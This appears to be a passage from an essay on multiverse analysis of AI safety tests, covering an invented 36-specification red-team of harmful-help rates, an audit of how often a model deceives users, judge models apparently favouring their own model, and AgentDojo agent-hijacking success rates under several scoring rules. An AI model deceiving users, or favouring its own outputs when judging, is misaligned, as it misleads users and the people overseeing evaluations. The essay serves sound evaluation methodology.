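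A safety tester could use the same test to compare two models. The tester would toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' results, then recalculate every specification. Suppose the new model looks safer than the old one in 30 of 36 specifications. If the models were equally safe and the specifications were independent, the new model would do this well about once in 29,000 tests. If the specifications instead had a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when they share the same replies, it would do this well about one time in three. Counting the 36 results as independent studies would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

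This test needs a comparison because its baseline is "no difference". A single model's attack success rate has no such baseline, so a curve of those rates can only show how much the rate depends on the method.

### A red-team test with 36 specifications

Suppose a red team sends 200 harmful prompts to a model and reports the share that elicit harmful help. The team considers three scoring rules, three attempt budgets, two system prompts and two model judges, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 specifications. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

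| What counts as harmful | Attempts per prompt | Developer's system prompt, judge A | Developer's system prompt, judge B | No system prompt, judge A | No system prompt, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete, usable help | 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Complete, usable help | 100 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 33 |
| Substantial help | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Substantial help | 10 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
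| Substantial help | 100 | 29 | 35 | 38 | 45 |
| Any help | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Any help | 10 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Any help | 100 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 60 |

The results run from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 11.5. A developer who wanted a low figure could report 1 per cent by counting only complete help on a single attempt with the company's own system prompt. A critic who wanted a high one could report 60 per cent by counting any help within 100 attempts with no system prompt. Each could defend every choice, but the curve would show both figures at its ends.

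The team can find out which choice matters most by averaging the results for each option. Going from one attempt to 100 raises the average from 2.6 to 38.1 per cent, and going from the strictest scoring rule to the loosest raises it from 11.7 to 24.9 per cent. Removing the system prompt adds about five points, and changing the judge adds three or four. Most of the dispute therefore comes from the number of attempts, and arguing over the judge would resolve little of it.

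The table also shows results that both sides should accept. The attack works on at most 6 per cent of prompts with one attempt per prompt, and on at least 20 per cent with 100 attempts.

### The first uses with language models

Vaccaro ran her 2,430 specifications to see whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to estimate higher after hearing a high number and lower after hearing a low one. She combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the suggested number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the suggested number, to above 1.

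A researcher could choose three models that all showed the effect and present their agreement as a check on the finding. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness. The nine models may really differ, and one question may produce more anchoring than another, so her results do not show that it is impossible to say whether models anchor. Only the rule for extreme answers is a choice about how to analyse the same replies. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor.

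Fairness researchers had taken up the method earlier. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposed it partly to prevent "fairness hacking", or searching for a set-up in which a model looks fair.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study of German politicians' language. The original researchers had used a language model to label sentences, and concluded that politicians from left-leaning parties more often signal communion, meaning warmth and concern for others. Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis with 960 combinations of labelling method, training data or prompts, sentence sample and final statistical model. Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original, so the multiverse analysis gave the finding some support.

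The choice of labelling method caused much of the variation. Some models failed to label many of the sentences. Teuken failed on more than half in every combination, and an older type of language model produced nothing usable in 36 combinations. The missing labels were unevenly spread across the parties, so dropping them could distort the comparison. Researchers seldom report such failures, but safety testers should, because a judge might most often fail to give a verdict on the strangest replies, which may also be the most harmful.

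The grid omitted DeepSeek-V3, the model the original study relied on, because Linde and colleagues ran only models they could host themselves. Their 960 results therefore show what happens with other methods, but none repeats the method behind the published finding.

### Microsoft's audit of deception

The example closest to a safety evaluation comes from Microsoft. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) built a tool that records every measurement choice in a written file and runs the audit from that file. They used it to test how often GPT-5.5 avoids deceiving users. Grok 4.3 played the user in 120 six-turn conversations, and a judge checked each conversation against ten criteria. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

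With GPT-5.5 as its own judge, 82 per cent of conversations passed. Fogliato and colleagues then measured ordinary variation by repeating the audit without changing the method. Judging the same conversations again gave 81 to 83 per cent, and generating new ones gave 82 to 87. Several reasonable changes moved the result further:

- Using GPT-5.5 instead of Grok 4.3 to play the user raised the pass rate above 90 per cent.
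- Telling the judge to flag only clear violations also raised it above 90, while telling it to flag any plausible violation lowered it to about 80.
- Replacing the judge gave 80 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 95 per cent with Grok 4.3.

The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges differed by only two points overall, but they also disagreed about which conversations failed. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them failed, both failed only ten.

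The judge also changed the ranking of models. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 18 points under one judge and trails it by 17 under another. With 120 conversations per model, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Both judges ranked their own model first, and earlier research has found that models can favour their own output. The Grok judge did not rank Grok first, but its three scores are too close to support any ranking. Three judges are too few to show whether self-preference explains the reversal.

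The number of criteria can also affect the pass rate. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion 2 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a faultless conversation judged on ten criteria has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one. A developer could raise an unchanged model's pass rate by merging criteria, and a critic could lower it by splitting them.

Fogliato and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the exercise for three other behaviours. For replies to people in crisis, results under the worst conditions and under a natural mixture differed by more than 30 points. For guessing users' sensitive attributes, no change they plotted moved the overall rate by more than about six points. Some safety scores are therefore more fragile than others, and a critic who dismissed them all because of the deception result would be overgeneralising.

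They advise against treating a gap between two models as decisive when reasonable changes in method move the scores by more than that gap. The rule is useful to developers and critics, but it depends on which changes the testers tried. Fogliato and colleagues tried a selected set and did not run a joint test.

### Scoring rules for attacks on AI agents

Testers can also apply several scoring rules to results they already have. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) did this with AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The same recorded attacks had very different success rates depending on the scoring rule, though the models tested are now old.

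| Way of calculating the rate | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on the agent's usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Google could cite the published method to show that Gemini was safer than GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI could cite either of the other two to show the reverse. Claude 3.5 came first under all three, and under two more that Qin and Tong tried. Some positions in a ranking can therefore depend on the method while others do not, and a report that only called this ranking "not robust" would omit that Claude 3.5 came first under all five methods.

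Such checks require the original records. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in a large public collection and found that 110 lacked something needed to reconstruct a past claim, such as the individual results or the judge's decisions. The code was often available, but rerunning it would have produced new data.

Some evaluators of frontier models already publish part of a multiverse analysis. METR, for example, published its main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration alongside the results of other analysis choices.

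### How the choice of specifications can mislead

The choice of specifications is also flexible, so a developer or critic could shift the median and still truthfully say that they had reported every result. In the invented red-team test, a developer could add two judges that search for a few banned phrases and miss all the harmful replies. This would add 36 specifications with a result of zero, bringing the total to 72, and cut the median from 11.5 to 0.5 per cent. A critic could instead reach 72 by adding budgets of 200, 500 and 1,000 attempts, which would raise the median to at least 28 per cent.

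Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly combinations with a poor option can outnumber sound ones. If an analysis involves five choices, each with one good option and one bad one, only one of the 32 combinations (3 per cent) uses the good option every time. With two bad options per choice, the share falls to 0.4 per cent. The median result then mostly reflects bad analyses and can obscure a real effect.

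One of Del Giudice and Gangestad's examples is Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Its multiverse included more than 15,000 measures of well-being made from parts of longer questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the whole. Unreliable measures weaken correlations. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.20 with the full questionnaire would shrink to about 0.08 with one item.

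Poor options can create false confidence as well as doubt. Linde and colleagues imagine a researcher with a billion observations who calculates the average a million times, each time leaving out a different value close to the middle. The million results would be almost identical, but the researcher would learn nothing about the choices that matter.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend deciding what to include in a multiverse by asking whether the options are equivalent. If two judges match human scorers equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary and both belong in the multiverse. If one is clearly worse, testers should drop it. If nobody knows whether they are equivalent, testers can run both but should treat the result as exploratory. This is good advice, but applying it requires judgment. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that without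 preregistration, researchers could call options equivalent whenever doing so supported their conclusion.

Different specifications may also answer different questions. The success rate for one request should differ from the success rate for an attacker allowed 100 tries, so the gap between them is not uncertainty about either. The same is true of tests with and without the developer's system prompt, if one describes a product and the other the bare model. Rohrer and colleagues note that a reanalysis of the football study greatly reduced the disagreement by keeping only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question. A red team should therefore show its results separately for each attempt limit and product before combining them.

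Readers may also wrongly conclude that a model is 90 per cent likely to be safe because 90 per cent of specifications show it to be safe. Rohrer and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Hall and colleagues, who named this mistake the "illusion of probability". The percentage depends on how many options the researchers listed for each choice, and the results are not independent because they share data.

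Rival groups can run specification curves on the same data and reach different conclusions. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the link between technology and teenagers' well-being was small, while Twenge and colleagues found a substantial negative link for girls who use social media. The two analyses partly address different questions, so both could be right, but neither ended the dispute.

### When to use the median and when the worst case

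A median suits claims about typical behaviour, but the worst case is better for claims about what an attacker can obtain. An attacker can keep trying, reword a request or switch to a product with weaker safeguards, and needs only one route that works. Averaging in the failed routes would therefore understate the danger. The worst case would overstate the risk for an ordinary user, who doesn't look for such routes.

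Testers should apply the worst case only to choices that an attacker controls. Using a more lenient judge or a looser definition of harm does not make a reply more dangerous. In the invented test, an attacker with direct access to the model can make 100 attempts and leave out the system prompt. For this attacker, the three scoring rules and two judges give six results, which run from 27 to 60 per cent with a median of 41.5. For someone who sends one request through the developer's product, the six results run from 1 to 4 per cent with a median of 2. These two medians and their ranges are more informative than the developer's 1 per cent, the critic's 60 per cent or the overall median of 11.5 per cent, which describes neither person.

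A median over specifications is not an average over users. The 200 prompts are all harmful requests, so even the 2 per cent figure does not measure behaviour in ordinary conversations. The worst-case result is usually too high because it is the highest of many noisy results. Testers should run that specification again on new prompts before publishing the result as a rate.

### The cost of extra specifications

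A multiverse analysis does not need a separate test for every specification. The hypothetical red team would need 40,000 replies (200 prompts × 100 attempts × 2 system prompts), and only the second system prompt requires new replies from the model. The team could take the results for one and ten attempts from the same replies. If the two judges graded each reply on a scale, one grade from each judge would serve all three scoring rules, so the team would need 80,000 judgments.

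A multiverse analysis takes far more effort when each specification requires new work by people. A team of expert red-teamers cannot repeat a two-week exercise 36 times, and a laboratory trial like Active Site's cannot be rerun for every version of the task. Such teams can still vary how they score and analyse the data they have. Linde and colleagues recommend a small multiverse of the most important choices, preregistered because researchers also have leeway in deciding which choices are important. They criticise a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, many of them questionable, as misleading and wasteful.

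### Specifications that both sides choose in advance

Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole multiverse, including the rule for summarising it, such as reporting the worst case. This would stop developers and critics from adding options after seeing which way those options moved the result, but either could still register a one-sided list.

Other people can help choose the list of options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025), a tutorial for psychologists, recommends crowdsourcing because a researcher working alone can still add or omit options selectively. Linde and colleagues suggest that independent experts check the list before the analysis, ideally as part of a registered report.

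A developer and a critic could go further and write the list together. OpenAI and CCDH, for example, could have agreed on a set of prompts, tested both the API and the app, and scored the replies under each side's definition of harmful. Readers would then have seen how much each disagreement affected the harm rate, even if the two organisations still disagreed about which rate mattered.

A developer and a critic will not accept all of each other's options. Qin and Tong separate the interpretations they accept from those they consider plausible but disputed, and report how the conclusions change when they add the second group. The developer and critic could do the same, and publish any option they rejected outright with the reason. An independent body could rule on options that one side calls invalid, and keep hazardous prompts private.

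Agreeing on a test has its own risks. A critic who depends on the developer for access might give up an important option to keep it, and a developer might agree only to attacks its safeguards already stop. The list also cannot include attacks nobody has thought of yet. Testers therefore need to be free to look for new attacks outside the agreed test and to publish what they find as a separate result.
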